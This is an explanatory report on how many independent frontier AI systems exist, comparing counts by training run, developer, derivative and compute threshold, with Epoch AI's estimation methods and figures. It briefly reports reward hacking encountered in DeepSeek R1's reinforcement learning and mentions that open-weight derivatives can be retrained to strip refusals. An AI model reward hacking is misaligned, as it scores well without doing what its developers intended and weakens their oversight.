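# How many independent frontier AI systems exist: training runs, developers and open-weight derivatives

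## What is being counted, and why the number matters

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Researchers and regulators usually identify them by the amount of computation used to train them. Several organisations build these systems, most build more than one, and some release theirs for anyone to copy and alter. The number of systems therefore depends heavily on what counts as a system, and reasonable answers range from a few dozen to well over a hundred thousand.

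The number matters for estimating the risk of harms that need only one bad system, such as a model that helps its users build a weapon or one that pursues a goal its developer never intended. If each system has a small chance of being bad in this way, the chance that at least one is depends on how many independent systems there are.

Call each system a draw, meaning one chance for the rare bad property to appear. Let p be the probability that a given draw has the property and n the number of draws. A single draw is free of the property with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, these probabilities multiply, so all n draws are free of it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one draw has the property is whatever remains:

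1 − (1 − p)^n

If p = 1%, the chance is about 11% with 12 systems, about 28% with 33, and nearly 100% with 150,000. The last two numbers of systems are close to published counts. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts roughly 30 publicly available models above one common size threshold in April 2025, and Constellation Research quotes a count of 151,448 published models built on Alibaba's Qwen family.

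Nobody has measured p for any property of this kind, and 1% serves only as an illustration. Smaller values change the picture a good deal:

| Chance per system (p) | n = 12 | n = 33 | n = 150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 28% | near 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 3.2% | near 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 78% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.003% | 14% |

If each system independently has a 1% chance of having some property, the chance that at least one has it passes 50% at 69 systems and 95% at 299. It therefore makes a real difference whether the right count is 12 or 33, but practically none whether it is 15,000 or 150,000. For a one-in-a-million property, the gap between 12 and 33 hardly matters and the gap between 15,000 and 150,000 does, because the chance is only noticeable when the count is very large.

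The formula assumes that the systems are independent and that they all have the same p. If the outcome were always the same for all n systems, the chance would stay at 1% however many there were. If p differs between systems, the formula becomes one minus the product of the separate (1 − p) terms. Uneven values change the result little as long as the average is right. For example, if one of twelve systems has a 12% chance and the other eleven have none, the overall chance is 12%, compared with 11% for twelve systems at 1% each. The serious mistake is to apply a p that seems plausible for one population, such as newly trained models, to a much larger population of a different kind, such as compressed copies of those models.

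### How a model comes to be

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine the model's output in response to an input (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025). Training from scratch starts with random weights and gradually adjusts them as the model tries to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection. For the largest models, this takes months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, starts from a duration of about 100 days in its projection *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). One such continuous effort is called a training run, and the model it produces is the base model.

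A base model can continue a text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further in a stage called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and a scoring rule rewards the better ones. Through these methods, models learn to follow instructions, reason at length before answering, and refuse harmful requests. Post-training does not count as a new training run because it begins from existing weights.

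The next step is release. Many developers keep the weights private and offer access through a chat site or a programming interface, so outsiders can send requests to the model but can't download it. Others publish the weights for download, which makes the model open-weight. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that anyone can then run the model outside the developer's interface and adapt it to new uses. The developer also has no practical way to recall the copies.

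Most of what people publish after adapting a model ends up on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models there and traced which came from which. A model made from another model's weights is a derivative, and it can arise in several ways:

- A fine-tune is the result of further training on new data.
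- An adapter is a small set of extra weights that modifies the original when the two run together.
- A merge combines the weights of two or more models.
- A quantisation stores the same weights at lower numerical precision, so that they fit on cheaper hardware.

A quantisation involves no further training, which makes it a repackaged copy and arguably no new system at all.

Derivatives have derivatives of their own. In one family that Laufer and colleagues mapped, an IBM base model had eighteen direct derivatives, five of them fine-tunes and thirteen quantisations. Only two of the eighteen had further derivatives, yet the family included 146 derivatives over five generations.

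### One family, several totals

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the open-weight models V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. They are two systems if we count models but one if we count training runs, because both derive from the same run. The survey *DeepSeek* (2025) reports that this run covered 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text) and produced a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the model's size as 671 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then turned V3-Base into V3.

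DeepSeek also built R1 from V3-Base but trained it differently. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the company first applied reinforcement learning alone to V3-Base. The resulting model, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself, the company fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of conversational examples, applied reinforcement learning, did supervised fine-tuning again on a broader mix of tasks, and finished with a second stage of reinforcement learning. It named three intermediate versions.

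Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because both come from a single training run. It describes R1 as post-trained from V3. Strictly, both derive from V3-Base, but this does not affect the total. Someone choosing between them would count two models.

The R1 release alone contained eight models: R1, R1-Zero and six smaller "distilled" models. DeepSeek made the distilled models by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models (Llama is Meta's open-weight family) on text that R1 had generated. Their weights descend from other companies' training runs, and R1 contributed only training data, so by the definition above they are derivatives of Qwen and Llama rather than of R1.

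Outsiders added many more. An undated copy of the model's Hugging Face page, *DeepSeek R1*, lists 318 fine-tunes, 122 adapters, 4 merges and 66 quantisations of R1. That makes 510 derivatives, or 444 without the quantisations. Within weeks of the launch, a Hugging Face user, fdaudens, reported more than 800 derivative models, a figure that probably includes derivatives of the six distilled models.

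At p = 1%, the formula gives a 1% chance of at least one bad system if the models are counted as one system, about 8% if the same models are counted as eight, and more than 99% if they are counted as 510.

### Which unit suits which flaw

A count of independent frontier AI systems could reasonably use training runs, developers or derivatives as its unit. None of these is right in every case, because bad properties can enter a model in different ways, and the unit should match how the property enters.

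Training runs are the natural unit to count when the concern is a flaw that arises unintentionally during training. One documented example is reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on the reward signal without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. DeepSeek's researchers encountered this problem and kept learned reward models out of R1-Zero's training because such models had proved vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. In R1's second reinforcement learning stage, they used rewards based on human preferences only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because they had found that longer exposure may lead to reward hacking.

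The same example shows a limit of counting training runs. This flaw comes from post-training, which differed between V3 and R1, so one model could have it and the other not, yet the count treats them as one. Epoch AI leaves out post-trained variants because there may be a great many of them and they are hard to track, but it acknowledges that some could be significant in their own right. It also mentions a possible compromise from guidelines for the European Union's AI Act, under which a modified model counts as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

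When the concern is a flaw in an organisation's choices, developers are the right unit to count. To make R1 safer, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 106,000 prompts, with answers labelled safe or unsafe under the company's own guidelines. If those guidelines had a blind spot, every model the company trained with them would tend to share it, and ten such models would count as roughly one independent system. The same applies if a developer habitually does too little testing before release or protects its weights poorly against theft.

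Most developers carry out several training runs, but developers can still outnumber training runs when some build on another developer's model. In November 2025 the American company Deep Cogito released Cogito v2.1, a fine-tune of DeepSeek-V3. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) describes Cogito v2.1 as the leading US open-weight model of the time. The two models come from one training run, although their developers are in different countries and make their own safety decisions.

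Derivatives matter most when users change a model deliberately. R1's MIT licence permits modification and redistribution, so anyone with enough hardware and skill may retrain it, including to remove its refusals. The lottery picture fits badly here because no single p describes every derivative. The chance of a dangerous property is high if a version's maker set out to strip the safety training, while a quantisation made to save memory probably has almost no chance of gaining a new one. Raising (1 − p) to the power of 510 therefore mostly reflects how often people repackage R1. It would be more useful to know how many people try to make a dangerous version and how many succeed.

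If R1 came out of training with a hidden defect, most of its derivatives would presumably inherit it, and those models would all have the defect because of the same training outcome.

Heavy use of a model also does not create more draws. At their peak in June 2025, V3 and R1 handled 75.6% of the open-model text on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models (Lambert and Brand, 2026, *The ATOM Report*). Millions of conversations give a flaw more occasions to do harm without giving it more chances to get into the weights.

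### What counts as frontier

Whichever unit is counted, the count needs a cut-off, because there are a great many small models and most arguments about catastrophic risk concern only the most capable ones. The usual measure is training compute, expressed in floating point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that the training hardware performs. Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, but outsiders can often estimate it.

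Compute thresholds can be fixed or relative to the largest training run so far. The EU AI Act uses a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risk, and forecasters also track 10^26. Epoch AI uses a relative threshold, counting a model as near the frontier if it used more than 10% of the compute of the largest run to date. Kumar and Manning use the same factor of ten for their "frontier-connected" threshold.

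A relative threshold can be lower or higher than a fixed one. In 2023 the largest model in Kumar and Manning's data was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the relative threshold was 5 × 10^24 and included models that a fixed threshold of 10^25 excluded. In February 2025 xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26, which raised the relative threshold above 10^25. A model trained with exactly 10^25 FLOP was then no longer in the relative count, while a model slightly above that level stays in the fixed count permanently.

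The count depends on whether the compute threshold is fixed or relative to the largest training run. Kumar and Manning projected that the number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would grow faster each year and reach a median of 165 by the end of 2028. They projected that the number within a factor of ten of the largest run would stay at 14 to 16 new models a year. If each model independently had a 1% chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad model would be 81% among 165 models and 14% among a single year's 15.

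Whether a fixed or relative threshold is better depends on the danger. If a model becomes dangerous once it can do something specific, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen, it remains dangerous after better models appear, so a fixed threshold fits. If the danger is that a model can overcome current defences, older models matter less each year because defences improve as AI improves, and a relative threshold is probably better.

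## How a model is placed above or below a compute threshold

Counting the models above a compute threshold requires knowing each model's training compute, which developers often don't publish. Epoch AI keeps the largest public database of AI models, but according to *Records*, the page that documents the database's fields, only 1,429 of 3,731 models (38%) have a training compute figure. Many of those figures are Epoch AI's own estimates.

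In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP. To build the list, its researchers searched for candidates, estimated the compute of each, left out further versions of models they already had, and rated their confidence in each estimate. The choices made at each step change the total.

### Finding candidates

Epoch AI looked for candidates among recent releases from leading labs, the top scorers on benchmarks, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. It reviewed all recent releases from the companies it knew had enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA and ByteDance. It checked the other developers in its database more briefly.

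The researchers used benchmarks mainly to find lesser-known developers. A model became a candidate if it scored at least as well as the weakest of the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra, all of which Epoch AI places at or above 10^25 FLOP. For Chinese models, the researchers used two China-focused leaderboards and a lower bar, including any model that outscored those just below the threshold, such as Yi Lightning and Llama 3 70B. This kind of search favours models that perform well, so it could miss a mediocre model trained with 10^25 FLOP if its developer submitted it to no leaderboard.

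English-language news also misses many models. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, describe an earlier Epoch AI search for models above the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. They searched in 15 other languages and read the top 100 results for three to six keywords in each. Chinese was among the most productive languages, and Baidu searches for terms such as "trillion parameter" found many large models that were new to them. They also searched Hugging Face for models with at least a billion parameters and more than 100 downloads. Epoch AI now runs an automated search every week and expects to add major models within two weeks of release.

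A product is not always evidence of a separate model. When Rahman and colleagues wrote, Salesforce was selling a chatbot called EinsteinGPT that might have used a custom model or passed requests to one of OpenAI's. Researchers searching public material can't settle such cases or find training runs that nobody announced.

To enter the database at all, a model needs reliable documentation and a component that learns, and someone must actually have trained it. Epoch AI's projections cover only notable models, which have to meet a further test. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, any one of these is enough:

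- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far if that is higher
- more than a million monthly users
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark
- comparable historical importance, or a decision by Epoch AI's staff that the model matters as much as the others

Epoch AI's wording of its notability criteria varies, and its page of common questions sets the citation minimum at 1,000. This hardly matters near the frontier, where nearly every model qualifies on cost or performance, but it matters a lot at lower compute levels. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP. It regarded 156 of them as notable and had specific compute estimates for 84 of the notable ones, so the count at that level could vary almost fourfold depending only on the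 filter.

### Three ways to estimate compute

If the developer has published the model's size and the amount of training text, the estimate is a short multiplication:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. When the model processes a token in the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts the backward pass at about twice the compute of the forward pass, so it adds another 4 operations. If the developer trains on the same text more than once, its tokens are counted each time.

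Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold.

For mixture-of-experts models, the formula should count only the active parameters, because each token passes through only part of the network. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but, according to its technical report, uses only 37 billion for any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, counting all the parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP and put the model well above the threshold. Counting only the active ones gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the threshold, and V3 is not among the 33.

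Another route goes through the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that it achieves in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of the time waiting for memory or for one another. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical for large training runs. In its worked example, training OpenAI's image model ImageGPT took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on one V100 chip. A V100 can perform 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second, a day has 86,400 seconds, and Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 30%. Multiplying these figures gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

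Epoch AI prefers to calculate compute from parameters and tokens where it has the data, because developers rarely report the utilisation figure that the hardware method needs. The two methods can agree closely when the details are public. For Llama 2 70B, Epoch AI obtained 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from the hardware and 8.4 × 10^23 from parameters and tokens, a difference of about 9%. Hardware estimates are much less reliable when the inputs are rumours. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, relies on secondhand reports about the chips and the length of the run. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI estimated the chip time by dividing the known training cost by a cloud provider's rental price.

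If a developer discloses neither a model's size nor its training hardware, Epoch AI estimates the training compute from benchmark scores. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, so a score is some evidence of compute. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known, and reads off the compute that corresponds to the unknown model's score. If the model has scores on several benchmarks, Epoch uses the median of the estimates. Because training methods improve over time, Epoch kept only reference models that were at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

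Epoch AI tested this method by removing models of known compute from the data and estimating their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, which used 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP but was estimated at 4.6 × 10^24.

For a count, an estimate mainly needs to fall on the correct side of the threshold, and two of the seven test estimates did not. Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25. A Llama 3 model took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 2.0 × 10^25. Both errors would have added a model to the list. Seven tests are too few to establish an upward bias. But even if errors are equally likely to be too high or too low, they will move more models above the threshold than below it, because many more models sit below any high threshold than above it.

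Epoch AI doesn't use benchmark scores to estimate training compute for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. These models do extra computation while answering, which raises their scores without any extra training compute. Video generators have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared the quality of their output instead. Meta reported that its Movie Gen model took slightly under 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 produce better video, and both companies have a lot of computing power, so Epoch AI judged that both models were probably above the threshold.

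### Which versions count as one model

Epoch AI counts the compute used to train a pretrained model toward the training compute of any model built on it. A fine-tune of Llama 3.1 405B therefore starts at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, however little compute the fine-tuning added. Without a rule against double counting, every derivative of a model above the threshold would also be above it.

The list has a rule for related versions of a model, which excludes the many variants and fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 405B. For the database as a whole, Epoch AI prefers the version in each family that used the most compute and adds others if they are notable in their own right. Its projection of future model counts is stricter and includes only new training runs, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as one model there.

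The 33-model list doesn't follow the projection's stricter rule. It has separate entries for GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Epoch AI includes o1 and o3 partly because OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o, the three entries represent one training run, and the list would shrink to 31 under that rule. Outsiders also can't be sure whether pairs such as GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo came from separate runs.

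Separate entries make sense for counting the chances for post-training flaws, but 33 is probably too high as a count of training runs.

In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says it expects most fine-tuning to use less than a third of the original model's training compute, and so not to create a new model under the European Union's one-third rule. For Llama 3.1 405B, one third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore use 10^25 FLOP to modify it, as much as the whole training of Inflection-2, without creating a new model under the rule.

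### How firmly the 33 models stand

Epoch AI gives most records in its database one of three confidence labels, each representing a 90% interval. A "Confident" value should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "Likely" value within a factor of 10, and a "Speculative" value within a factor of about 30. The label applies to the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size.

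Epoch AI labels a compute figure Confident if the developer reported it or if the researchers had to guess only the utilisation, which usually falls within a narrow range. More ambiguity lowers the label. For example, the developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, said that they trained it for a week on one V100 chip but not which number format they used, which could change the estimate fourfold. Speculative records rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for unpublished details, and Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example. With a factor of 31 in each direction, GPT-4's 90% interval would run from about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

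The list of models above 10^25 FLOP uses its own labels, with 9 entries marked high-precision, 14 low-precision (including GPT-4) and 10 speculative. The high-precision estimates mostly come from published model sizes and datasets, as for Llama 3.1 405B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B. Many of the low-precision estimates come from benchmark scores. Eight of the ten speculative entries have no compute figure.

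Sorting the models by their distance from the line, with the benchmark method's average error of 2.2 as the yardstick, gives four groups:

| Position | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| On the list, estimate above 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 13 | Grok-3, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o |
| On the list, estimate from 1.0 to 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 12 | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Inflection-2 |
| On the list, no estimate | 8 | o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sora |
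| Not on the list, but not ruled out | 22 | Kling, Seedance |

Of the twelve models near the threshold, four have high-precision compute estimates, including Inflection-2, whose developer reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. An error allowance of 2.2 is far too large for these four. It is reasonable for the other eight, though it may be too small for some of them.

A single entry can involve a lot of judgement. Inflection-2.5's developer said that it used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, and below the threshold. But the model outperforms Inflection-2, so Epoch AI assumed that it had used at least as much compute as Inflection-2 and entered it at exactly 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The list also includes Llama 4 Behemoth, whose estimate is preliminary because Meta was still training it.

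Models with estimates further from the threshold may also be on the wrong side of it. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated GPT-4o at 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP (10th to 90th percentile). That leaves roughly a 10% chance that GPT-4o belongs below the threshold, even though the list puts it at 3.8 × 10^25. The range for Sora Turbo, a version of Sora, was 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, with the threshold at the midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

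The evidence behind the count of 33 is also consistent with a count as low as 13 or as high as 55. Neither extreme is likely, since the errors would all have to be in the same direction. The range still matters, because at p = 1% the chance of at least one bad model would be 12% for 13 models, 28% for 33 and 42% for 55.

### What strains the method

In 2024, Rahman and colleagues confirmed 81 models above 10^23 FLOP and found another 86 that might have been above it, but lacked the details to confirm them. Since then, the missing information has shifted to the most important models. The mid-2025 list has no compute figure for GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Veo 3, all recent models from the largest developers.

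Developers can estimate their models' training compute much more accurately than outsiders can. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) let them use any method, including the two formulas above, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. Even that accuracy wouldn't settle every case, because six of the estimates on Epoch AI's list are so close to the threshold that a 30% error could put them below it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on compute figures that companies report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to check those figures or to establish that a company has disclosed every relevant run.

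#### Reinforcement learning after the first run

Estimates based on parameters and tokens work best when nearly all the compute goes into pre-training, the run that produces the base model. Until about September 2024, developers usually used around a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Reasoning models introduced since then need much more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) roughly estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold for the same performance.

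OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, so a ranking by training compute would place GPT-5 lower, even though it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding.

Compute for reinforcement learning is also harder to measure. The model spends much of the stage generating answers to be scored, and chips do this less efficiently than ordinary training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training on the chips that two Chinese companies used. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. With the appendix's range, compute estimates for the same number of chips running for the same time could differ by a factor of ten.

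The growth of post-training also makes the rule against double counting harder to justify. Epoch AI's projection would count a base model and the model trained from it as one, even if the developer spent as much compute on reinforcement learning as on the base model.

Post-training can change a model a good deal with very little compute. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that a team at Thomson Reuters made by further training Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-397B. The final training run lasted three weeks and cost less than $450,000. On the team's own set of benchmarks, which leans towards legal work, the average score rose from 73.0 to 78.5, compared with 79.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The gains were uneven, and the coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9.

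The hardware formula gives a rough ceiling on the compute. The team never had more than 368 of NVIDIA's B200 chips, each with a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If all of them ran for three weeks at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 6% of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A count of training runs above that threshold would therefore exclude Thomson, but Chen and colleagues also retrained the model to follow different values, and that kind of change could introduce or remove a dangerous property.

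#### Data from other models

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models generated. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train the larger model that generated its data, and leaves the question open.

The European Commission says a developer must count the compute it used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including data it later discarded. If it generated 100 samples and kept the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. It doesn't have to count the compute used to train the model that generated them. It can also leave out compute used for publicly accessible synthetic data, reward models, safety tests, and experiments whose only benefit was what the researchers learned. If it merges existing models, it must include the compute that went into all of them.

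The compute that the Commission leaves out can be far larger than the compute it includes. Suppose a teacher model with 100 billion active parameters writes a trillion tokens. Generating text requires only forward passes, at about 2 operations per parameter for each token, so this takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2% of the 10^25 threshold. Training the teacher may have taken more than the whole threshold. A student model could therefore gain much of the ability of a model above the threshold while staying well below it.

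Epoch AI has started to record these components separately. A copy of its data that DataHub updated in March 2026 has fields for post-training compute, the base model's compute, and the compute behind distillation or synthetic data. It also marks some models as "maybe" over 10^25 FLOP. Researchers could use such fields to recount the models under different rules, as long as developers disclose enough to fill them in.

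#### More capability for the same compute

Better training methods let developers reach a given level of performance with less compute each year. Epoch AI cites estimates of the yearly gain that range from a factor of 1.8 to 5.3, which compound to about 6 and 150 over three years. If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, a developer in 2026 could match it with between 1.4 × 10^23 and 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the new model would not appear on a list of models above 10^25 FLOP. The models above a fixed threshold therefore become more capable each year, and more models below it are as capable as those it was meant to include.

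The same progress distorts estimates from benchmark scores, but upwards. A newer model scores higher for the same compute, so comparing it with older reference models overestimates the compute it used. For this reason, Epoch AI chose not to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute from its scores and put the model on the list as speculative. Newer reference models with known compute would correct the distortion, but frontier developers have been publishing fewer training details.

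## Counts above compute thresholds since 2020

Published counts of large models grew fast at every fixed compute threshold until mid-2025. They have barely grown since, although developers have kept releasing models. The table gives the total number of models known to have passed each threshold by the date shown.

| Date | Above 10^23 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
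| End of 2017 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| End of 2020 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| End of 2021 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| End of 2022 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| End of 2023 | 74 | 4 | 0 |
| March 2024 | 81 | – | 0 |
| October 2024 | 127 | – | 0 |
| End of 2024 | – | 24 | 0 |
| April 2025 | – | 30 | 2 |
| May 2025 | at least 324 | – | – |
| Mid-2025 | – | 33 | 2 |

Most of the 10^23 column comes from Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), and the March 2024 figure comes from Rahman and colleagues. The totals for 2021 and 2023 are calculated from the total of 32 at the end of 2022. Rahman and colleagues found 21 new models in 2022 and 42 in 2023, which gives 11 at the end of 2021 and 74 at the end of 2023.

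Rahman and colleagues count 11 models above 10^23 FLOP for 2020 in the summary of their report, but only two in the body. The two are evidently the models that came out that year, Google's Meena and OpenAI's GPT-3. The 11 looks like the running total for the end of 2021 with the wrong year attached. Kumar and Manning's data support this. Their running total, which seems to start in 2020, is two for that year and nine by the end of 2021. Adding the two game-playing models that DeepMind published in 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, makes 11.

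The jump to 324 in May 2025 is partly due to a change in what was counted. The earlier totals include only models whose compute Epoch AI could confirm, while the 324 are models it considered likely to be above the threshold. Adding the unconfirmed candidates to the earlier totals allows a fairer comparison and gives 167 in spring 2024 and 221 in October 2024. On that basis, the count roughly doubled in the 14 months to May 2025. The confirmed total had more than doubled in each of 2021, 2022 and 2023.

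The first model counted above 10^25 FLOP was GPT-4, in March 2023. Kumar and Manning count four models by the end of 2023 and, citing Epoch AI, 24 by the end of 2024. The total reached 30 in April 2025, after six more models in two months, and 33 by the middle of the year.

Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP still had 33 entries in November 2026, which can't be the true number. The newest entries date from about May 2025, and the list lacks xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI describes as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The underlying database is current, since Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page records an update on 24 November 2026, but the list has not kept up, so 33 is best read as a figure for mid-2025.

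So few models exceed 10^26 FLOP that revising one estimate can noticeably change the count. Grok-3 was the first, in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning report two such models that April. Epoch AI's list also has two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 only in May, so the second model in the April count must have been a different one, which Epoch AI has since moved below the threshold. The estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, is speculative. Grok 4 brings the known total to three.

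### Growth at the frontier and behind it

More and more models exceed any fixed compute threshold because the largest training runs keep growing. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run grows tenfold in about 17 months. A level of compute that only one developer could reach at the start of that period is at most about a tenth of the largest run by the end, and many other developers can afford it.

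The number of new models each year shows the difference between the two kinds of threshold:

| Year | New models above 10^23 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 7 |
| 2021 | 6 or 7 | 19 |
| 2022 | 21 | 16 |
| 2023 | 42 | 11 |

The right-hand column is from Kumar and Manning. It has the larger number in 2020 because the relative threshold was still below 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3, the largest language model of that year, used 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and a tenth of that is 3.1 × 10^22. By spring 2023, GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, had raised the relative threshold to 2.1 × 10^24. So while the yearly number above the fixed threshold grew about twentyfold, the number near the frontier rose and then fell.

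Epoch AI also finds slow growth near the frontier, though from a lower level. Since 2010, the median year has had three models above its 10% line. The number trends upward by 11% a year, which would double it in six to seven years, but Epoch AI calls the trend weak. Over the same period, the yearly number of notable models with known compute grew by 18%.

Using the same database and the same factor of ten, Epoch AI gets a median of three a year, while Kumar and Manning get between seven and 19. Some of the gap arises because Epoch AI's median includes the early 2010s, when few people trained large models. Some may come from Epoch AI's rule that post-trained variants don't count separately. Epoch AI also describes a rapid increase from 2019 to 2024, while Kumar and Manning's figures fall after 2021. The safest reading is that the number near the frontier has stayed between a handful and about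 twenty a year, with no firm trend.

A relative count also depends heavily on when a new model sets the record for training compute. Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, held the record through 2024, which gave other developers a year to catch up. Kumar and Manning's model gives a median of 31 new models within a factor of ten of the largest for 2024, about twice its figure for any later year. Grok-3 then used about nine times as much compute as Gemini Ultra, which raised the factor-of-ten threshold from 5 × 10^24 to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

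Only six of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list have compute estimates at or above the new threshold: Grok-3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.5, Llama 4 Behemoth, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini Ultra itself. Eight others have no estimate, so the number could be as high as 14. At p = 1%, the chance of at least one bad model is 6% for those six, compared with 28% for the whole list.

Epoch AI's database uses another relative definition, in which a frontier model is one that ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released. This is useful for tracking how much compute the leaders use, but it is a poor measure of how crowded the frontier is, because there are ten places however many models are close behind.

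### Notable models per year

The number of notable models of all sizes has followed a different path. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives these totals from Epoch AI's data:

| Year | Notable models |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 50 |
| 2021 | 78 |
| 2022 | 91 |
| 2023 | 119 |
| 2024 | 98 |
| 2025 | 95 |

Stanford HAI reports the change from 2024 to 2025 as a decline in releases. But the data are a snapshot from 12 February 2026, six weeks after the end of 2025, and Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database, so the 2025 count may still rise.

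There is good evidence that counts for recent years are too low at first. Epoch AI checked a year-old snapshot of its database and found a similar decline that began in an earlier year. A model that qualifies through citations may need years to collect them. This delay would affect academic work most, and Stanford HAI's total for 2025 includes only one model solely from academia, compared with 87 from industry. Earlier editions of the survey provide weaker evidence of the same pattern. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) counted 32 significant models from industry for 2022, while the 2026 edition counts 91 notable models for that year. Only part of the increase comes from models added later, because the criteria changed between editions and the later figure covers every sector.

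Lag explains the fall since 2023 less well. By February 2026, Epoch AI had had more than a year to add models from 2024, but its count for that year was still 21 below the count for 2023. The largest models also usually qualify at once, on cost or performance.

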